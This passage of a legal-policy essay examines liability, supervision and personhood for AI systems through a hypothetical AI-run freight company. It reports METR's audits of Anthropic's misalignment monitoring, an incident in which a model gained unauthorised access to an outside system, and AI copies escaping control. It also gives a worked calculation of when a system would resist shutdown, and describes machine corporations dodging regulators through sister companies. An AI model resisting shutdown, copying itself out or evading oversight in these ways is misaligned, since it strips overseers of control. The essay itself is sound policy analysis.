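Splitting a business could also exempt a more common risk from the rule. As a single company, Maria's business would need capital for the fire, because the rule covers a 1 per cent risk. Each of her ten smaller companies has a risk of only 0.1 per cent, so none would need capital for the fire if the regulator tested them separately.

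From these three features Zucca derives three remedies:

- The law should add together the liabilities of entities under common control.
- Developers should be liable for harm caused by defects in their models, and should hold capital to pay for it.
- Regulators should judge a capital rule by the care it encourages as well as by whether it keeps entities solvent.

The case for the second remedy is weaker if the companies use different models, or give the same model such different tools and instructions that the companies seldom fail together. It also assumes that developers now pay for little of the harm. Europe's new product liability law may make that less true there, although the law mainly helps injured individuals, not businesses that lose money. The analysis does not count against every form of legal recognition, since a legislature could let an AI system sign contracts in its own name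 while leaving its owner liable for all its debts.

### The Roman fund and its digital versions

A Roman slave traded with a fund called the *peculium*, which also limited how much the owner owed. But the limit depended on what the owner had done, so the Roman rules are more useful here than a simple comparison with a company would suggest.

| What the master had done | What he owed on the slave's contract |
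|---|---|
| Left the slave to trade with the fund | Up to the value of the fund |
| Received the proceeds of the deal | What he had received, even if the fund was empty |
| Ordered the deal | The full amount |
| Put the slave in charge of a shop or ship | The full amount, for deals within that job |

*Operational Agency* (2026) describes the contrast between the first and third rows as liability that grew with the master's authorisation. A master could normally deduct what the slave owed him before other creditors were paid from the fund, but if he knew that the slave was trading with it, he lost this priority and had to share any shortfall with them.

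These rules covered contracts. When a slave damaged someone's property, the master could pay compensation or hand the slave over to the victim. A master who knew what the slave was doing and could have stopped it had to pay in full.

Under these rules, Maria's liability would be limited to the company's fund as long as she had left the AI manager alone. If she told it to book paint thinner as ordinary cargo, or watched it do so, she would be liable for the full amount. The weakness is that an owner who never checked on the AI would be safer from liability than one who did.

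Modern writers have proposed several versions of the fund. The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo discussed a "digital peculium" in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). Scherer (2016), in *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?*, noted that a system with its own assets would give victims an obvious source of compensation. Leibo and colleagues suggest something like an escrow account, which would require AI agents to have registered capital or insurance. They also mention bank accounts that deactivate when they run out of money.

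Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, a July 2026 commentary, proposes giving an AI agent a budget but no legal personality. It notes that Roman liability also depended on what the master had ordered, how much authority he had granted and who benefited. A proposal that copies only the cap on liability omits these other rules, which were the ones that protected creditors.

The moral objection to the comparison is that slaves were human beings, and the law let them trade because it was profitable for their masters. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, admit that slaves could think and feel in ways that they say AI systems cannot. They draw on Roman experience without treating Roman law as a blueprint. They note that several remedies existed side by side, and that the Romans gradually adjusted the balance between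 owners and outsiders. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, is warier of looking to Roman law for solutions, and ties the law of slavery to the master's power, around which Roman society was organised.

Heine and Quintavalla also wrote that slaves could do far more kinds of work than AI systems could do autonomously. That difference has shrunk since 2023, and other practical differences matter more. A master had to buy or raise each slave, so he could not easily create a hundred slaves, each with a tiny fund. Many slaves hoped to buy their freedom with the money they built up, so they had a reason to protect it that an AI manager may lack. And handing a victim a copy of the software would mean little if the owner kept another.

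Chesterman thinks personhood could let people "hide behind synthetic fronts", and that a liability shield for AI would add to the problems courts already have with limited liability. Alexander and colleagues accept that compulsory insurance or human oversight could help people injured by AI systems with no assets, but they expect either would require substantial changes to existing law.

### Who would watch the system?

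A remedy can compensate victims without making anyone more careful, so it matters who would gain from checking on the AI system. The table shows how each remedy would apply to Maria's original company and its $50,000 specialist.

| Remedy | Who gains by watching? | Would anyone pay for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Treating linked companies as one | The owner of the group | No; this only stops her from gaining by splitting |
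| Minimum capital | The owner | Yes, if she has more than $5 million at stake |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Yes, if it can check the precaution and covers most of the harm |
| Owner liability for poor supervision | The owner | Yes, if she has more than $5 million to lose and victims can prove neglect |
| Developer liability | The developer | Only if the precaution is a change to the model |

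Treating Maria's ten companies as one would let a victim of any of them claim against the capital of all ten. Her expected loss would return to $10,000, which is still too little to justify hiring the specialist. The rule is useful because it stops her from escaping the other remedies, but it requires a court to find out who controls each company, and owners can make that difficult. Fagan expects some owners to hide their connection to AI systems to avoid tax, and group liability would give them another reason to do so.

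A higher capital requirement gives the owner more to lose. Maria would hire the specialist if the company held just over $5 million, because 1 per cent of that is more than $50,000. Pearson reports that American capital rules are widely credited with making banks more cautious. But an honest owner with a safe system would have to tie up the extra money too. Pearson gives the example of an 80 per cent capital requirement for American banks, which would push much of their lending to less regulated firms.

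Capital is even less reliable when no human owner stands to lose it. In mid-2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage their own corporations. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody could hold them accountable, Milei replied that an agent that valued its survival or resources might fear bankruptcy. Pearson thinks the threat of bankruptcy would mostly work on agents already inclined to obey the law. The capital would still help compensate victims, but no person would have a financial reason to watch the agent.

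Insurance can replace capital that the owner does not have, just as an insured driver does not need enough cash to pay for a five-car pile-up. An insurer that covered the whole $10 million would charge Maria at least $100,000 a year. She would hire the specialist if the insurer then dropped most of that charge. The insurer might also inspect the agent's records or refuse to cover some kinds of cargo, so the company would have an outside supervisor with its own money at risk.

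This depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful owner from a careless one. Insurers rely heavily on past claims, but Pearson notes that an agent able to abandon its legal identity could also abandon its claims history. An insurer would therefore need to track the owner and the model as well as the company.

Shared defects are harder to insure. An insurer with 1,000 customers like Maria can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, if their accidents are independent, and it can set its premiums accordingly. If all 1,000 use the same model and the only risk is a shared defect, the insurer will probably have no claims for decades and then $10 billion of them at once. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. A sensible insurer would limit how many customers it took with the same model, or press the developer for evidence that the model was safe.

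If Maria were personally liable for poor supervision, the cap would not apply when she had been careless. If a reasonable owner would have hired the specialist, victims could claim the full $10 million from her own savings. The law would have to count failing to check for problems as carelessness, or owners would benefit from staying ignorant, as they could under the Roman rules. It would also have to require insurance or a guarantee from someone with money, since the owner might be another company with no assets.

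Liability for carelessness can work better than strict liability when the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. The safer release carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable one carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the developer, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. If liability depends on carelessness, it might owe nothing if it chooses the safer release.

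The same reasoning applies to Maria's company. Suppose that sending smaller loads would cut the damage from a fire to $2 million without making a fire less likely. Under strict liability, this precaution is worth nothing to Maria, because she would still lose her $1 million in a fire. If the precaution protected the company from liability, it would be worth up to $10,000 a year to her. But the victims of a careful company would then receive nothing from it, so they would need another source of compensation, such as a public fund.

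Victims may also struggle to prove that a developer or owner was careless when the cause lies inside a model. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer a developer's negligence if the model behaved much as a criminal would, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect. A legislature could extend this inference to owners, but should do so cautiously, because an owner can do little about a fault she had no way to detect.

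Developer liability places the cost on the party best able to repair a shared model. Fast Company Middle East points out that if the law puts duties only on the companies that use a model, the developer may do less and leave the product no safer overall. But if only the developer paid, Maria might stop checking how her manager used a good model, so she and the developer both need to bear some of the liability.

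A rule that moved liability from the developer to the AI system as the system became more autonomous would be even worse. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* raises the concern that such rules would encourage developers to release highly autonomous systems. It describes the legal scholar Batenka’s proposal to instead give AI systems fewer legal rights and obligations as they become more autonomous.

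Developers have limited funds too. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a leading AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other leading companies should pay the rest. He models this on the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

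The proposal is meant to make rivals watch each other. Because a competitor's accident could cost them money, they might agree on safety standards and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. A developer might take more risks if others would pay, so Friedman suggests that the others pay only after the developer has exhausted its own funds. He adds that rivals who suspected recklessness would have more reason to object to it.

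The incentive to monitor is plausible, but competitors may not be able to see enough of one another's work to act on it. The formula also relies on measures of a company's size, namely computing power, model size and revenue, and none of these falls when the company tests its models more thoroughly. A careful company could therefore owe as much as a careless one of the same size, unless the formula also took account of audits.

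Developer liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems, because investigating a new risk may create evidence that victims can later use against the developer. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He does not think any change to the liability rules would be enough to solve this problem. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

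## What must a supervisor be able to see, change and stop?

Whoever supervises an AI system must be able to find out what it has done, limit what it may do next, and stop it. None of this requires owning the system, just as a health inspector can close a restaurant that belongs to someone else. An owner is usually the first supervisor because she already has the passwords, but she also earns money while the system runs, and limited liability leaves other people with much of the cost of a mistake. The law can give the power to stop a system to someone with no share in its profits, and must do so if the system has no owner.

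### Four possible supervisors

Suppose the AI manager of Maria's freight company makes 600 bookings a day and has started booking paint thinner as ordinary cargo. An independent auditor, a regulator, a court or Maria herself might correct this. The table shows their usual powers, which a statute could change.

| | What can it see? | What can it order? | How fast does it act? | What if it fails? |
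|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The company's records, but seldom the inside of a rented model | Anything within the company, including a shutdown | In minutes, if she is watching | The harm continues, and she may lose only her capital |
| Independent auditor | Whatever a contract or statute opens to it | Usually nothing | In weeks or months | Other people rely on a false assurance |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Changes, fines or a suspension | In hours in an emergency, otherwise in months | Victims can seldom sue it, so reform is up to the legislature |
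| Court | Evidence that the parties bring or that it compels | Almost anything, against people within its reach | In days for an urgent order, in years for a final judgment | A higher court can correct it, if someone appeals |

Maria can act fastest if she notices a problem. Her records show what the agent booked and at what price. Only the developer can examine or repair a rented model, but the developer may never see the bookings.

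A regulator can demand records from Maria and the developer, and an emergency power like the one in Delaware's draft would let an official suspend the company at once. But *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites research which found that regulators concentrate on the last stages of a system's life, such as deployment and monitoring. By then the developer has made design choices that are hard to undo. A freight regulator could stop Maria's bookings that afternoon and still have no control over the training that led the model to misread a shipping code.

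Courts have the widest powers, but they act only when someone applies to them, and mostly after the harm has happened. A judge could order Maria to switch off the agent, or could freeze the company's account or appoint a receiver. Maria could also ask a court to lift a suspension that the regulator had imposed by mistake. Courts therefore work better as a check on other supervisors than as a replacement for them.

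An auditor's influence comes from publishing her findings or from refusing an approval that a lender or insurer wants to see. An audit helps only if someone with the power to act reads it.

### Registration, records and limits on authority

A supervisor first needs to know that an AI system exists and who answers for it. Banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), one reason is that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent or check what the customer allowed it to do. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues published the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a legal and technical design for checking agents' actions as they happen. It treats an AI agent as a registered object, not a person, but a legislature could adapt its tools for systems the law recognises as persons.

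The design has ten components. For the paint maker's freight agent, the main ones would work roughly like this:

1. An independent registry lists the agent and ties it to an identified legal person, in this case the paint maker.
2. The paint maker attaches a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can also apply. It might limit the agent to non-hazardous goods unless the logistics manager approves.
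3. A program called the legal interlock checks each booking against the instrument. If the agent tries to book paint thinner without approval, the booking fails.
4. The agent carries proof of its authority in a "legal envelope". A carrier's software can check this before accepting an order, much as it could check the signature of an algorithmic corporation.
5. A control plane, which is a system for managing other systems, holds the legal record and shows whether the agent's authority is still valid. The paint maker can withdraw that authority at any time.

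A system with unclear ownership fails at the first step, registration. If the paint maker and the developer each insist that the agent belongs to the other, the registry has nobody to tie it to, and carriers that deal only with registered agents will refuse its orders. This gives the two firms a reason to settle ownership before an accident, whereas Fagan's rules for orphaned software settle it afterwards.

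The instrument could also cover an agent that loses contact with its principal, the person it acts for. If the agent's authority depended on a daily confirmation from the paint maker, that authority would lapse when the confirmations stopped, even if nobody had noticed a problem. A newsletter like Fagan's would lose its right to charge subscribers within a day, instead of trading until its money ran out. But an ordinary network fault would also halt the freight agent, perhaps with forty lorries on the road. It would probably be better to let the agent complete existing bookings for a short time but make no new ones.

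An agent that loses its authority keeps running, though, and a carrier outside the scheme can still take its orders. Blycha and colleagues accept that the scheme would prevent more harm as more participants joined. It is also unproven, since they were still running simulations of it when they published. The registry's public record would leave out names, so an injured driver might need an official or a court to tell him whom to sue.

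Blycha and colleagues do not want the companies that build AI agents to own or run this infrastructure, because nobody should be the judge in their own case. The same reasoning applies to an agent's records. If Maria or her agent can edit the log, it is weak evidence, so someone who cannot profit from changing it should hold a copy.

A record of actions is easier to trust than a record of reasons. If an AI agent books six drums of thinner as general cargo, the carrier's own files can confirm the booking. The agent might say it did this because the product list described the thinner as non-flammable. An investigator can check the list but cannot be sure that it led to the booking, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that played no part in its decision. The stated reasons are still worth keeping because they can show investigators where to look first.

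To cover a system that nobody owned, the registry would need one large change, which is to accept a guardian or public supervisor in place of the owner. The entry would identify who could stop the system, but would give that person no claim to its earnings.

### What audits show about monitoring today

The best evidence on how well people can monitor AI systems comes from audits of developers that use their own models. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since examined Anthropic more closely.

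Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that its models might pursue goals the company did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. It describes monitoring, some of which searches records after the event, and safeguards that block some actions altogether, such as running a model in a closed environment called a sandbox. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July.

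Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, less because of its safeguards or training. If so, that protection will weaken as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

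Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. On 15 October, Anthropic announced much wider access for METR. Kanehiro Akinai (2026, in Japanese) reported that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

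Wider access has not let METR show its readers much more. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions in general terms, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

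Audits are also slow. On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. By then, sixteen weeks had passed since 15 July, enough time for Maria's agent to make more than 67,000 bookings.

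Preparing for an audit can uncover incidents that earlier checks missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found files while gathering records for METR in August, and that these led it to an incident from January in which one of its models had gained unauthorised access to an outside system.

An auditor who finds a problem can do little except publish it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research, but METR had no power to make the company pause anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some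 of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The October review, published a month later, suggests that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. But METR still lacks the authority of a bank regulator, which a bank cannot send away.

None of the models in these audits is a legal person, and METR was considering catastrophes rather than mislabelled drums. But Anthropic has far more engineers than Maria will ever have, so she is unlikely to monitor her agent better than Anthropic monitors its models. A law on recognised systems should give auditors a right of access and require them to report to a regulator that can act on their findings.

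### Could the law suspend a system with a right to exist?

Suspension raises few legal difficulties if the law treats an AI system as a person only for convenience. It is harder to justify if the system has moral claims and something like a right to life. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that the state could lawfully switch off even such a system, provided that someone could switch it on again. They do not think any current system qualifies for such rights, and they do not recommend building one that would.

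An off-switch suspends an AI system, while a kill-switch destroys it. On one account, a right to continued existence would protect a system from permanent deletion and loss of identity. Suspension causes neither if someone saves the model's weights and current state. It does restrict the system's liberty, but the account treats liberty as a lesser right, and the law already restricts human liberty through quarantine, pre-trial detention and compulsory psychiatric care. Suspension would arguably be milder than any of these, because a detained person experiences the confinement and grows older, whereas a suspended system experiences nothing and can resume where it stopped.

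The human rights to life and security weigh on the other side. A state may breach international law if it fails to protect people from being killed by private parties. When rights conflict, courts often ask whether a restriction is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and restricts the other party no more than necessary. If suspending the freight agent would prevent the fire, deleting it does more than is necessary. Suspension also lets officials reverse a mistake and investigators still examine the system.

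In the United States, the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) would largely determine what process the system is owed. Under that test, a court weighs the affected person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest.

A three-day suspension would do the freight agent little harm, while a fire could kill someone before a hearing took place, so an official could reasonably suspend the agent first and hold the hearing afterwards. A two-year suspension would need much better evidence. Alexander and Simon point to *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state could commit someone to a psychiatric hospital.

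Alexander and Simon outline a procedure in which a trusted AI system that is not itself a person would watch AI persons and suspend any that met published signs of danger. The AI persons would also promise to report dangerous tendencies in themselves. A board of humans and AI persons would review each suspension, and a representative whom the suspended system had chosen in advance would speak for it. Reviews would continue at set intervals, because Alexander and Simon regard permanent suspension as equivalent to deletion. At each review, the government might have to show that no new method could correct the system without harming its autonomy.

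They consider AI-run companies an easier case, because a state can dissolve a company it has created. But someone would still have to switch off the software, as under Delaware's draft.

### Would rights make a dangerous system harder to stop?

Critics including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark fear that giving AI systems rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon reply that the law would allow a suspension and that rights might make systems easier to stop, because a system that can count on being restored has less reason to resist a shutdown.

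A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows when offering suspension instead of deletion might work. Suppose a system values finishing its work at 100 points. If it resists a shutdown, it has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and finishing the work, and otherwise people delete it, so resisting is worth 10 points on average. If accepting the shutdown means deletion, which is worth nothing, the system resists. If people instead promise a suspension that would reduce the work's value by a fifth, accepting is worth 80 points. Even if the system thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that people would keep their promise, accepting would be worth 16 points, so it would still accept.

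Suppose that a more powerful system has a 90 per cent chance of escaping. Resisting is then worth 90 points, which is more than it would get from a suspension even if the guarantee were certain to be kept. The guarantee therefore works best on systems that people could probably stop anyway. It also does little to discourage resistance by a system with a deadline, because an agent whose only goal is to get a load to Antwerp by Friday gains nothing from being restored on Monday.

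The promise also has to be believable. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who helped to devise the algorithmic corporation, doubt that a right not to be turned off would be believable by itself. In a commentary for LawAI, they use a formal model of conflict between humans and AI systems to argue that such basic protections cannot reliably make people safer on their own.

The promise Alexander and Simon suggest is easier to keep, because it lets people turn off a system that frightens them. But someone has to store the system while it is suspended. They cite Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its released models as proof that this is affordable, but that commitment lasts only as long as the company exists, and a public archive could keep the weights for longer.

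Shutdown is only one of a supervisor's powers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protections would hamper testing, confinement and involuntary changes to a system. Alexander and Simon leave for later work the question of whether an AI person could claim privacy against people who inspect its internal workings. If it could, a supervisor with the power to stop the system might be unable to tell when to do so.

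They expect few dangerous systems to qualify as persons, because a system would probably have to show that it acted morally and kept its promises. No existing test can establish this with confidence, and a system could change after passing one. Their procedure also relies on a monitor detecting danger in time, which looks optimistic given what METR found at Anthropic. They argue convincingly that the law could permit suspension. Their further claim that rights would make people safer depends largely on a companion paper and on assumptions about how AI systems would respond.

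A legislature that adopted the procedure would also have to protect officials who suspend a system in good faith. Otherwise, they might wait too long for fear of being sued.

### Is retraining a repair, a treatment or a replacement?

Someone has to correct the fault before Maria's agent can go back to work. If her company is the legal person, retraining the agent is a repair, while installing another model is more like appointing a new manager. Either way, the company's debts stay the same. If the agent itself is the legal person, its owner or guardian might argue that new weights make it a new person that owes nothing to the victims of the fire. The statute should therefore provide that the registered identity and its debts survive any change of software.

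Alexander and Simon compare compulsory retraining of a system with moral claims to court-ordered psychiatric treatment, and want courts to scrutinise such retraining closely. The comparison has limits. Medication can change how a patient thinks, but it usually leaves him with his memories and relationships. Retraining can change a system's goals directly, and the system may then approve of the change only because it was trained to. Alexander and Simon note that Schwitzgebel calls this kind of intervention "brainwashing", though they believe some retraining could be closer to education.

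A guardian would also have to distinguish teaching a system from replacing it. The distinction could depend on how much of the system survives retraining. If retraining removed most of its memories, aims and promises, the system would have been replaced, even if the name and bank account stayed the same.

Unlike a doctor treating a patient, a supervisor can save the original system before retraining it. If the retraining fails, she can restore the earlier version and try again. If it succeeds, the original may stay in storage indefinitely, which amounts to deletion by Alexander and Simon's standard. A court would have to decide whether the retrained system was the same person or a successor.

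Saving the original also protects evidence. After a fire, Maria or the developer might want to overwrite the faulty version quickly, for innocent reasons or otherwise, so a regulator needs the power to forbid changes as well as order them.

### Copies that run elsewhere

An order to suspend Maria's agent should cover the registered system and every copy that works for her company. If the order stops only one copy, another could take over its bookings a few seconds later. Europe's rules on high-risk systems will require a stop button or something similar, but Maria's button may control only the copies she knows about.

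If the fault is in a shared model, only the developer or a regulator could stop all the copies at once, and that would interrupt many harmless businesses. A narrower order might block bookings of hazardous freight until the developer fixed the fault, but let the agents keep booking other freight.

An owner cannot switch off a copy of an AI system that has escaped to someone else's computers. Arbel and colleagues expect such a copy to struggle to buy computing power, but Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 publication in which Anthropic warns that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Cloud companies would not stop those copies by refusing to sell them computing power.

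Copies also make a right to continued existence hard to apply. If every running copy were a person, a furniture maker that ended forty of them in an evening would have to store forty separate states. Alexander and Simon avoid this result for present systems because they do not think a language model's short-lived copies have the lasting identity that personhood requires. They suggest that identity may be easier to establish for a robot that holds its memory in its own hardware and cannot be backed up. To suspend that robot without destroying it, a supervisor would have to keep its hardware in working order.

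Deletion has the same problem with copies and leaves no way to correct a mistake. When Maria deletes her agent, she typically removes its instructions and memory, while the developer's model continues to serve other customers. If the law recognises the agent only for convenience, she should have to wait until investigators have saved the evidence and someone has taken over its unfinished bookings. For a system with a right to exist, Alexander and Simon would hold deletion to the same standards as the death penalty, which many countries have abolished. A court that ordered deletion could check that the known copies were gone, but could not be sure there were no others.

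## Should the law insist that people always own AI systems?

A legislature could avoid many of these problems by denying legal personhood to all AI systems and holding a human, or a company that humans control, responsible for each one. Victims would then always have somebody to sue. Four American states have banned AI personhood, but their bans do not address companies run by AI systems, which are a more likely route to it. The main argument against compulsory ownership is that AI systems that owned property would have a reason to cooperate with people. That argument relies on a model of conflict whose assumptions may not hold for real systems.

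### Keeping people liable

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that a legislature could create AI persons, but argue that it should not. People could use an AI person as a liability shield by giving it risky work and too little money to pay for any damage. Courts might also be unable to punish an AI person that violated people's rights, since it cannot go to prison and may own nothing worth taking. Bryson and her co-authors consider any moral interests it might have too uncertain to justify these risks.

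An underfunded legal person can harm its creditors, as the International Tin Council did. Governments had set up the council to steady the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds, and the House of Lords later held that the governments did not have to pay its debts. Unlike an injured driver, the traders could have asked for guarantees beforehand.

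Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions (Stanger and Schneier, 2026, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*). The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. The argument might have worked if Canadian law had recognised the chatbot as a person.

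Stanger and Schneier want Congress to make companies liable for the output of any automated system they build or deploy, unless a human adopts the output as their own. California already has a similar rule. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system has been unable to argue that the system caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). The rule removes a defence but leaves limited liability in place. If Maria's freight company used the agent, the company could not blame the agent, but Maria's savings would still be safe unless she had been personally at fault.

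Chesterman's more basic objection is that there is no clear category of AI system to recognise. The term covers everything from a spam filter to an agent that runs a shop. If a particular system needs some legal standing for practical reasons, he thinks existing legal forms can provide it. This is a good argument against direct recognition, but the company remains an alternative.

A statute that kept the owner liable for all of an AI system's debts would avoid the liability-shield objection, but some critics would oppose even that. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can have or be denied rights. They think the closest parallel to robot rights is corporate rights, which they say have mostly weakened workers, consumers and voters.

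### Machine corporations

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make the fullest recent case against recognition. They start from the rights that companies already have, and argue that almost any rights for AI systems would gradually lead to a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI.

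A machine corporation is a company with only AI systems in charge. Companies have acquired many person-like rights over several centuries, and an AI system running a company could use all of them. It could sue, lobby and pay for political advertising, including to win more rights for AI systems. It could also copy itself, so a right that is harmless when one person has it might be dangerous when a million copies do. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) gives voting as the clearest example, because AI voters could soon outnumber human ones.

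Markovic describes the paper's scenario, in which thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group challenges the regulator in court, moves assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. This resembles a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one actor runs many fake identities, except that each identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

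Criminal law would also have less force. A human manager tempted to break the law has to consider prison as well as fines, but the worst that can happen to a machine corporation is dissolution. Prosecutors often have to prove what a company's staff intended. In a machine corporation, the evidence would be in the AI system's reasoning logs, which might run to billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read.

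How far an AI system would inherit a company's rights is less certain than Hoel suggests. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, American companies have been free to spend without limit on independent political advertising. But in a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human has made any expressive choice when a platform's owners hand control to an AI tool. A court could use similar reasoning to deny free-speech protection to an advertisement that no human had approved.

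A few Delaware towns, including Fenwick Island, already let companies that own property there vote in local elections. If an AI-run company bought property in one of these towns, the town might have to decide whether the company could vote.

The risk of a slippery slope also depends on how easily a legislature could reverse its decision. A state can take back a company's powers to own property and sign contracts, as Alexander and Simon note, but it cannot take back a right that judges have found in the constitution or dissolve a company that another state or country created. The risk is therefore more serious for political rights than for commercial ones.

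Hoel and Aguirre do not oppose every use of AI in business. As Markovic reports, they recommend that:

- every company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction should have a named human being who genuinely controls it and answers for its conduct
- a national registry should give each AI agent an identifier, like a number plate, that links it to a human supervisor
- the law should ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and developers of opaque agents should bear more of the liability for harm
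- international standards against money laundering should cut machine corporations off from banks

The first recommendation is about control, which ownership does not guarantee. Maria would fail the test if she owned her company for years without checking a single booking. A guardian who could overrule the agent and was liable for neglect might pass it without owning anything.

Hoel and Aguirre admit they do not know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Someone who charged each of 1,000 companies $500 a year would earn $500,000 and could not supervise any of them properly. *Human Indignity* (2018) raised the same concern about human figureheads, and described a hypothetical "suicidal corporation" that another company creates to break the law and then cease to exist. A legislature could limit how many companies one person may answer for, and require each accountable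 person to have insurance.

Compulsory ownership could also amount to slavery if AI systems have experiences that matter morally. Hoel and Aguirre think today's systems are unlikely to be conscious. In their view, even if these systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, which requires a single subject that lasts over time rather than many short-lived copies. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" AI, networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would solve the problem only if developers knew which designs qualified, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness.

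### What the state bans provide

Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills against AI personhood or AI consciousness since 2022, and four have become law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The table compares those four laws with the main bills.

| Law or bill | Bars personhood? | Bars owning property? | Bars company office? | Who is responsible for harm? | Status |
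|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Yes | Only by implication | No | No rule | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | Yes | Only by implication | No | No rule | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Yes | Only by implication | No | No rule | Enacted 2024; under challenge in court |
| Tennessee | Yes, though accounts of its scope differ | Only by implication | No | No rule | Enacted 2026 |
| Ohio HB 469 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The owner or user; the developer for defects | In a House committee |
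| Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Never the AI system | Not law by September 2026 |
| Kentucky proposal | Yes | No known rule | No known rule | AI would not excuse a crime | Announced September 2026 |

AI was a minor concern in the earliest bans on AI personhood. Idaho's two-sentence statute, *Personhood Status* (Idaho Code, 2023), denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" and leaves existing kinds of company unaffected. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) interprets the Idaho and Utah statutes as a backlash against campaigns for the legal rights of animals and nature. A later bill in Washington state followed a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights.

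A more detailed law, Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI or in ten other categories, including plants, land and the weather. Its definition of legal personhood covers the rights and obligations of companies as well as those of human beings, so the state could not give an AI system even a company's status. It is less clear whether the state could give an AI system a single power, such as the power to buy insurance. If personhood is a bundle, as Kurki argues, a court would have to decide how much of the bundle the ban covers.

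The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a Utah court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional. It argues in part that the legislature made a decision that belongs to judges. The case was still pending in June 2026.

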